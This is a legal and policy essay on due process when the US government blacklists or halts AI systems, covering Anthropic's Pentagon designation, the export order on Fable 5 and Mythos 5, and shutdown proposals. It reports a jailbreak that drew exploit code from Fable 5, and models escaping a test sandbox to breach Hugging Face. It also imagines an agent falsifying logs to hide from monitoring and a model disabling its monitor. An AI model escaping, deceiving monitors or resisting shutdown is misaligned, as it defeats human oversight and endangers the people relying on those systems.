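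In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. Ralls had been able to argue its side to the committee that reviewed the purchase. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough, because Ralls had not seen the unclassified evidence and so could not tell what it needed to rebut.

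The D.C. Circuit applied the rule again on 18 August 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co. v. Department of Defense*. The department had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The label damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts and financial assistance. The court held that the department needed more than a general appeal to national security to justify labelling the company before hearing from it. This account of the decision comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

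Hesai won that argument, but the court sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the designation, as it had done for the Iranian group in 2001. A company can therefore prove that officials should have heard it first and still remain designated while they reconsider. That gives officials less reason to hold the hearing before they act.

In urgent cases, however, the government may act before a hearing. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit accepted that officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before notifying the group, because it could otherwise move the money. Powell had made the same argument about North Georgia's bank account. A company that learns it is about to be put on a list has no similar way to avoid the listing.

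### Five o'clock on Friday

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began as a contract negotiation. The department had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and attack a target without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not think Claude was safe for either use.

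On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. The government then took three actions, all of which Anthropic challenged:

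- On Friday afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War.
- A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
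- On 4 March Anthropic received a formal letter of designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a law that lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military computer systems.

The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it on the Monday after the two posts. Anthropic did not see the memo until after it had sued.

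A second letter arrived the same day under a different statute. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under that statute, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three actions on 26 March. She wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Anthropic "had no notice or opportunity to respond" and that this probably violated due process. She stressed that the department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. Anthropic had accepted this throughout and had offered to help with the change.

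Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the statute. She also held that the government should have heard the company before designating it.

### A bad name and a closed door

To reach that last conclusion, Lin had to find a protected interest. A company has no general right to win government contracts, just as Roth had no right to another year of teaching. But under a doctrine called stigma-plus, a person has a protected liberty interest when the government both damages his reputation and takes away something he had a legal right to.

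Lin's example was the Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). Wisconsin let officials post the names of people they considered excessive drinkers, and shops could not sell liquor to anyone on the list. The posting disgraced people and changed what they could lawfully buy. Roth had lost partly because nothing like this had happened to him.

Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, so by designating the company as one, the government in effect called it an enemy of the United States. The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no stigma and cited news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin thought these reports were weak evidence because by then her injunction had been protecting the company for weeks.

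The company had also lost the right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else. Lin relied on *Hesai* for the rule that this loss is enough. The government argued that some agencies had not yet complied when she issued the injunction. She answered that the president's and Hegseth's instructions to the agencies mattered, not how quickly the agencies followed them. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

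*Goldberg* left open whether a blacklisted contractor, who would not go hungry, could have some other reason for a prior hearing. Stigma-plus partly answers that question by providing a reason that doesn't depend on hardship.

Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's existing contracts were property, as the company had also argued. Nor did she decide whether the stigma was severe enough to shut Anthropic out of its trade, which would have been another way to show a liberty interest.

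### What a letter could have corrected

Lin then applied the Mathews test. She accepted that both sides could have important interests, so the result depended heavily on the risk of error and whether the government had any reason to hurry.

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it could not do this. Once a version of Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change on its own either. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department approves it for use.

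The government did not dispute any of this, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could "readily" have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had asked. Donnelly could have corrected his employer's mistake about the eye test just as easily.

By the time of the final ruling, the government was relying on another fear, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lawfare describes the concern as one about undisclosed guardrails that would enforce the company's own moral views and might endanger soldiers and civilians. Lin answered that the department tested each version and decided when to install it, so it had time to hear Anthropic before installing a new one.

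A letter from Anthropic would have dealt much better with the fear that it could reach a model on someone else's computers than with the fear that it would hide changes in the next model. Engineers can determine whether the company has that access, but whether it will train the next model honestly is partly a question of trust, and a promise of good behaviour won't satisfy someone who already doubts the company. Anthropic could still have explained the testing, and the government gave Lin no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But if hidden changes had been the department's real concern from the start, a prior hearing would have been less likely to change its mind.

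Lin doubted that they had been. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The change could mean that the department had learned something about the technology or was looking for a better argument. In either case, hearing from Anthropic before writing the memo would have helped.

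The government's best reply on notice is that Anthropic could hardly have been surprised, because it had been negotiating for months and Hegseth had told Amodei which label he would use. Lin agreed that the company knew the department objected to its terms. But Hegseth had not suggested at the meeting that Claude was insecure, and although Anthropic knew the penalty it faced, nobody had shown it the grounds for calling it a potential saboteur. Cook had been in a similar position after the president's post, but the Supreme Court decided her case under a statute.

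### Why the government could not wait

The government also argued that Anthropic had enough protection after the designation, since it could sue or ask the department to reconsider. Lin replied that officials need a strong justification for relying on later remedies alone. She saw no reason to treat this designation differently from the ones in *Hesai* and the Iranian group's case, and the government had not suggested any.

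The government also argued that section 3252 lets the department limit what it discloses. Lin answered that a department can obey a statute and still violate the Constitution. In any case, the government had offered no evidence that it had withheld notice to protect secrecy, and it had filed its entire record on the public docket.

The government's conduct did not suggest an emergency either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A week earlier, Hegseth had talked of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an enemy might sabotage it.

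The phase-out also suggests that the department had time to hear from Anthropic first. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic's lawyers called it contradictory for the department to require Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it. There is a reasonable explanation, since an army can't replace software overnight in the middle of a conflict and may worry more about a supplier it can't drop at once. But if the department had to keep Claude for months anyway, waiting a week for a letter would have added very little danger.

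Lin expected that officials could make many designations under section 3252 without first holding a hearing, either because the government would show real urgency or because the target would be a foreign actor with no due process rights. But Anthropic was an American company that did a large amount of business with the federal government, and the government had shown no urgency.

Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's label in place. The D.C. Circuit had found only procedural mistakes, but Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered one.

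### The second letter

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. The second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Unlike section 3252, it normally requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting. Hegseth invoked an exception that lets the agency postpone both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but the agency must then provide them as soon as practicable.

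The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's constitutional due process claim failed because the department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it "a fair opportunity to contest" the exclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic afterwards.

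The court was less definite about the statute. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no good basis for claiming urgency and so should have given notice first. In April, the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion during the lawsuit and called the meaning of an urgent interest one of several "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority avoided that question in September by holding that any mistake was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company had replied, and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to change his decision. Anthropic therefore could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped.

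The two courts also read the same events differently. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had discussed one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object.

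Katsas's strongest point was about future versions. Anthropic shapes each new model's behaviour through training, and the majority thought the military could not be expected to use an old version forever. A letter would have done less to settle this fear than any other, which helps explain why the majority cared less about when the letter came.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. She argued that because "manipulate" appears alongside words like "sabotage," it covers only deliberate, deceptive interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. If she is right, the exclusion was unlawful regardless of how much notice the department gave.

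| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The two posts and the designation under section 3252 | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason to act before a hearing | None shown | The need to move quickly |
| Was a later hearing enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Exclusion still in force |

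The difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic counted as a risk. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But that difference doesn't explain the disagreement about due process, because the same Constitution applies in both courts and the department sent both letters on the same day.

### Does losing later excuse the missing hearing?

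The majority has a respectable case. The country was in an active military conflict, and judges have good reason to be wary of deciding which software an army can trust. In April the D.C. Circuit had weighed that concern against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic also had a real chance to respond afterward. It saw the memo about two weeks after the letter and could explain how its technology worked. Hegseth refused to change his mind after receiving its response, and he might well have done the same if he had heard from the company earlier.

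But the harmless-error argument would let officials skip the prior hearing almost always without consequence. A company that wins its later hearing gets relief anyway, and a company that loses can't complain because its loss is taken to show that an earlier hearing would have been useless. In *Hesai*, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. White pointed out in *Loudermill* that an official with discretion is also easier to persuade before he acts. Hegseth had publicly announced that his decision was final before Michael wrote the memo. His refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done in February if someone had shown him that Anthropic could not switch Claude off.

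The constitutional holding relies on the need for speed, not on that argument. The case for speed seems weak given the phase-out and the continuing negotiations. The Court also let officials act first in *Mallen* and *Homar*, but in those cases a grand jury or the police had already found grounds for suspicion. Here, the only assessment came from the official who was negotiating with the company.

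The department could also have taken a milder step, similar to the paid suspension in *Loudermill*. It could have immediately stopped using Claude for its most sensitive work, which both courts would have allowed, and sent Anthropic Michael's memo with a week to answer before attaching the label and extending the ban to contractors. Katsas thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a good reason not to study each use separately, but a much weaker reason not to wait a week for Anthropic's reply.

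On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence, without the specific showing that the court's precedents require, and that an American company now "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". This is an advocate's phrase, but the comparison with the Iranian group's case is fair. On 20 November, while the petition was pending, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

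The government appealed the March injunction in California, and both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Both disputes could take years, and in the meantime only one of the two labels applies to Anthropic.

### A customer's decision

Both cases concern government purchasing. The designations controlled which products federal agencies could buy and which ones their contractors could use in military work. Neither ordered Anthropic to stop training Claude or serving it to anyone else. Hegseth went further in his post, telling every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with the company, even those unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

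The distinction matters because, as Lin accepted, a customer can usually change suppliers without holding a hearing. She objected to the label and the wider ban, which went well beyond the department's choice of its own software. An official who orders a company to switch off its own model is not acting as a customer. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone was much closer to that kind of order.

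## What have orders to halt an AI system looked like so far?

In June 2026, a directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use worldwide. It was based on export law, which controls what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department lifted the directive after 18 days. Since then, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed powers specifically for shutting down AI systems, but neither proposal is law.

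### A letter at 5:21 on a Friday

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending against cyberattacks. Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

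Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not tell Anthropic to turn anything off. An American in Ohio could lawfully have gone on using Fable 5, but without a licence, neither a Canadian colleague on a work visa nor Anthropic's own foreign employees could have done so.

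The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), so letting even a few foreign users through by mistake was risky. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order did not forbid the company from training new ones.

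The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

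Lawyers disagree about whether either provision covers the use of a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to his home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own system on a model's answers to an enormous number of questions, so access gradually gives away the technology. The essay finds this argument strained. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

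### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The Harvard essay objects that section 744.22 covers only some countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. One sensible reason for the wider ban is that an agent of a hostile government can open an account from a friendly country. Commerce later evaluated what it called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

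The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies had also warned the government about jailbreaks.

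These warnings were worth taking seriously because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which, by Anthropic's own account, can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If somebody had found a general way around them, a hostile intelligence service could have started using it that evening, and restricting the model a week later would not have undone the break-ins. But this argument for acting quickly depends on how much the jailbreak had really unlocked.

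Anthropic said the jailbreak had unlocked very little. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them. The company added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

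Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. But its claim about the other models is fairly easy to check, because anyone with the Amazon report could try the same prompts on them.

The government gave its fullest public defence of the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, appeared before a House committee. A member asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, according to S&P Global (2026), but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

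When the member asked whether his bureau had carried out that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, which tests AI models. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order may still have been right, because very good safeguards can have a flaw. But Kessler did not explain what the evaluation had found by 12 June, which a company would have needed to know to answer it.

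### Notice after the fact

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved the release. The same person said the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the order. Anthropic said that night that it had received only a letter without details and "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak.

Anthropic nevertheless knew enough to reply. By the time it published its statement on Friday, it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was behind the order, and had concluded that other public models could do the same. It could presumably have told Commerce this by phone that afternoon. Officials would have needed longer to check its claim, and Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon.

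On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when anyone in the government had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and whether Commerce had asked the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily. They also asked whether Commerce had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix any problems, who could restore access, and what criteria that person would apply.

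Another question was whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's process for consulting other agencies and the public before controlling an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so an order that took a product away from hundreds of millions of people needed approval from fewer agencies than an ordinary shipment might.

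Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly complained to Kessler that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### Eighteen days

Talks began at once and continued almost daily, and Anthropic's technical staff visited Commerce on Monday 15 June. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what people ask the main model. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

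On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. Fable 5 stayed under the restrictions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Commerce knew who would be using it, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back the next day. At the same time, Anthropic said it would give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models, notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. The company was already doing some of this. It is hard to tell how much of the rest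 it would have offered if its newest product had still been on sale.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government used a blunt measure because it has no standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies for them. The new classifier partly supports him, since it dealt with the reported technique and left the model running. But Anthropic had to build the classifier first, and it is unclear whether a cruder method could have blocked the technique within hours on 12 June.

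Anthropic complied with the order and did not ask a court to stop it. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, among other laws. The Next Web (2026) adds that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. A halt this short may end before a judge can rule on it, even if a company sues promptly.

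Commerce has kept the tool for later use. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know that if they don't take part, his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

### A kill switch for Homeland Security

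On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to shut down AI systems. OpenAI had disclosed the escape of two of its AI models days earlier, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

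The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires more than a capacity for catastrophic harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
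- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under these definitions, the secretary probably could not have acted against Fable 5 in June. The Amazon researchers had got the model to do something its safeguards should have stopped, but nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. A dangerous ability is not enough under the bill, even if the danger is great and someone has just found a way past the safeguards.

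The last definition, however, is very wide. Read literally, it could cover a shopping assistant that keeps pushing a product its operator never asked it to sell. The main check is that the secretary's orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a trivial lapse should not lead to a shutdown. The bill also applies only to systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, but the secretary could update both definitions by rule.

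The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Orders could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. The listed measures do not include halting training. The company would have to preserve the model weights, so it could restart the system if the secretary changed his mind.

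Suppose an AI system that helps run a power grid ignores an instruction to stop, and the secretary orders its developer to shut it down at noon on a Monday. The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask him to reconsider, but the system stays off in the meantime. If the developer asks at the last minute, he has until noon the following Monday to decide, and his silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the judges to rule and no date on which the order would lapse.

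The bill does not require the secretary to hear the developer before the shutdown, or to give it the evidence when he issues the order. He must report his determination to Congress, but the developer might have to write its petition within two days without knowing exactly what it had to rebut. But the secretary would have to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

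The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It has no force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### California's recommendations

California's plan goes back to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that contained a kill switch. He revived the idea in an executive order in September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Government Operations Agency then drew up recommendations with its emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

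*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models and that the state have authority to order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency". The stated reason for haste is that AI models had escaped from testing environments in dozens of recent incidents and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms.

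A second proposed power would apply earlier, by letting the state cap the development as well as the use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike Lutnick's order and the federal bill's list of measures, this power directly targets development. A developer under such a cap might have to stop work on a system that had not yet harmed anyone.

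In his announcement, Newsom did not define an emergency, name the official who would give the order or set a time for reviewing it. Legislators would still have to write these details, which matter to a company that has to comply. The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. That could give officials an outside assessment of a model before any emergency arose, so they would depend less on a rival company's report or the developer's own assurances.

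For now these are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Asking a court instead

In November four nonprofits sought a halt without going through an agency. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze development of the most advanced AI, citing the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A judge can sometimes issue a brief emergency order after hearing only one side, but would normally have to hear the companies before imposing a longer freeze. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge who had no part in bringing the complaint, whereas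 Lutnick both judged the danger and gave the order.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, June 2026 (lifted after 18 days) | Fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models | The Secretary of Commerce | Afterwards, in almost daily talks |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 (introduced) | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Afterwards: a petition within 48 hours, a decision within five days of it, and court review with no deadline |
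| California's recommendations, November 2026 (not yet law) | "An emergency" for a shutdown; the risk of catastrophic harm for a cap on self-improvement | The state, with no official named | Not specified in the announcement |
| The nonprofits' suit, November 2026 (filed) | Alleged risks of cyberattack and catastrophe | A court | Normally before any lasting order |

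## Which features of the hearing-first cases would an AI halt share?

Anthropic got no hearing before Commerce's June order took effect, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not guarantee one to the next developer. Whether the Constitution requires a prior hearing depends on what the government orders and what could go wrong while it listens. Imagine that an official sends one of three orders to an American AI developer:

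- The pause: the developer is training a model in a guarded data centre with no internet connection. Government testers examine a partly trained copy and report that it tried to switch off the program monitoring it. The official orders the company to stop training.
- The withdrawal: criminals are using the developer's public model to break into hospital networks. The official orders the company to take the model offline.
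- The deletion: the official decides that a finished model is too dangerous to keep and orders the company to destroy every copy of its weights.

The developer would first have to show that the order takes away a protected interest. The developer's computers and weights look like property, but if it needed a licence to train or release a model, it would have to show that the law entitled it to that licence. Roth failed to show such an entitlement to his job.

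| | Pause | Withdrawal | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's loss | Time, and the cost of idle computers | Income and customers | The model |
| What it might dispute | What the test result means | Whether its model made the attacks possible | Whether a milder step would be enough |
| What could move before a hearing | The weights, though not the data centre | The criminals, to new accounts or another model | A hidden copy of the weights |
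| Milder steps | Tighter security, or a ban on release | Blocking accounts or some kinds of request | Locking a copy away |
| Harm during a short delay | Low if the data centre is really secure | High if the attacks continue | Very low once the copy is locked away |

### What the developer could get back

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a paused run can restart from the latest one. The company keeps its computers, its data and nearly all its progress. It still has to pay for idle machines, and it may lose its lead if a rival releases a similar model first. The run can restart after a later hearing, but the company can't recover the lost time. Doehr was in a similar position, because he kept his house but might have lost a buyer.

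The withdrawal does more damage, because the company loses income at once and its customers may go elsewhere. Legion LegalTech sued only 11 days after it lost Fable 5. Fable 5 came back only "after weeks of being shut down" (Londoño 2026), and a business that went through that may well choose another supplier for its next product. A large developer can survive this more easily than a welfare recipient can survive without her payments, but the Court did not require hardship like hers in *Fuentes*, *Doehr* or *Good*.

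If the official orders the deletion and turns out to be wrong, nobody can return the model. The company could train another from the same data, but it would have to pay for all the computing power again and wait months, and the new model would not be identical.

An AI developer also could not count on suing for damages afterwards, unlike the warehouse company in *Cold Storage*. People can sue the federal government for money only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded most claims over officials' policy judgments.

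### What a one-sided file can miss

White thought a judge could assess Mitchell's payment record on paper. A test result looks like the same kind of evidence, but while the transcript would show that the model stopped the monitoring program, it might not show why. Loudermill's file had the same weakness, because it proved that he had a conviction but not that he had lied about it. The testers may have told the model to free up memory when the monitoring program was using most of it. The developer's engineers could run the test again without that instruction and send the results the same afternoon.

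The Fable 5 order depended on a similar question of interpretation. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who writes about AI policy for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security. She told the Wall Street Journal that the information the jailbreak produced was far more valuable to people defending computer systems than to attackers. An official could reasonably disagree, since attackers can also use a list of weaknesses. But an official who had seen only the report that Fable 5 found weaknesses might not have considered which side the information helped more.

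In the hospital case, the developer would have the account records, so it might be able to show that the criminals had used a rival's model or that it had closed their accounts the day before. If the records instead confirmed the official's fears, the developer would probably take the model down without an order.

An AI system may falsify the evidence about itself, which the property in the older cases, such as Fuentes's stove, could not do. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm whose AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, over several weeks. The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. If an official asked the firm for its side, the firm would sincerely answer that everything was fine.

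If the model could have changed the developer's records, officials have good reason to compare the developer's reply with records the model could not have changed, such as the hospitals' own logs. They have a weaker reason to deny the developer a chance to reply, because it still knows things they don't, including which computers the agent runs on and which accounts it can use.

### The building and the file

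An AI developer has some property it could move before a hearing, like the yacht, and some it could not, like Good's land. Nobody can hide a data centre, but a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are "more numerous, smaller and less visible".

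A large American company has much less reason to smuggle out its weights over a temporary pause than the lessees had to sail off with the yacht, because it expects to resume the run and would be in far worse trouble if investigators found a secret copy. Thieves are a more realistic danger, but warning the developer does not help a thief who never hears the warning.

The model itself might also try to leave. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken out of an isolated testing environment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. An official should therefore ask for proof when a developer says its data centre is sealed, and should telephone rather than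 email the developer about a possible halt if the model can read the company's email.

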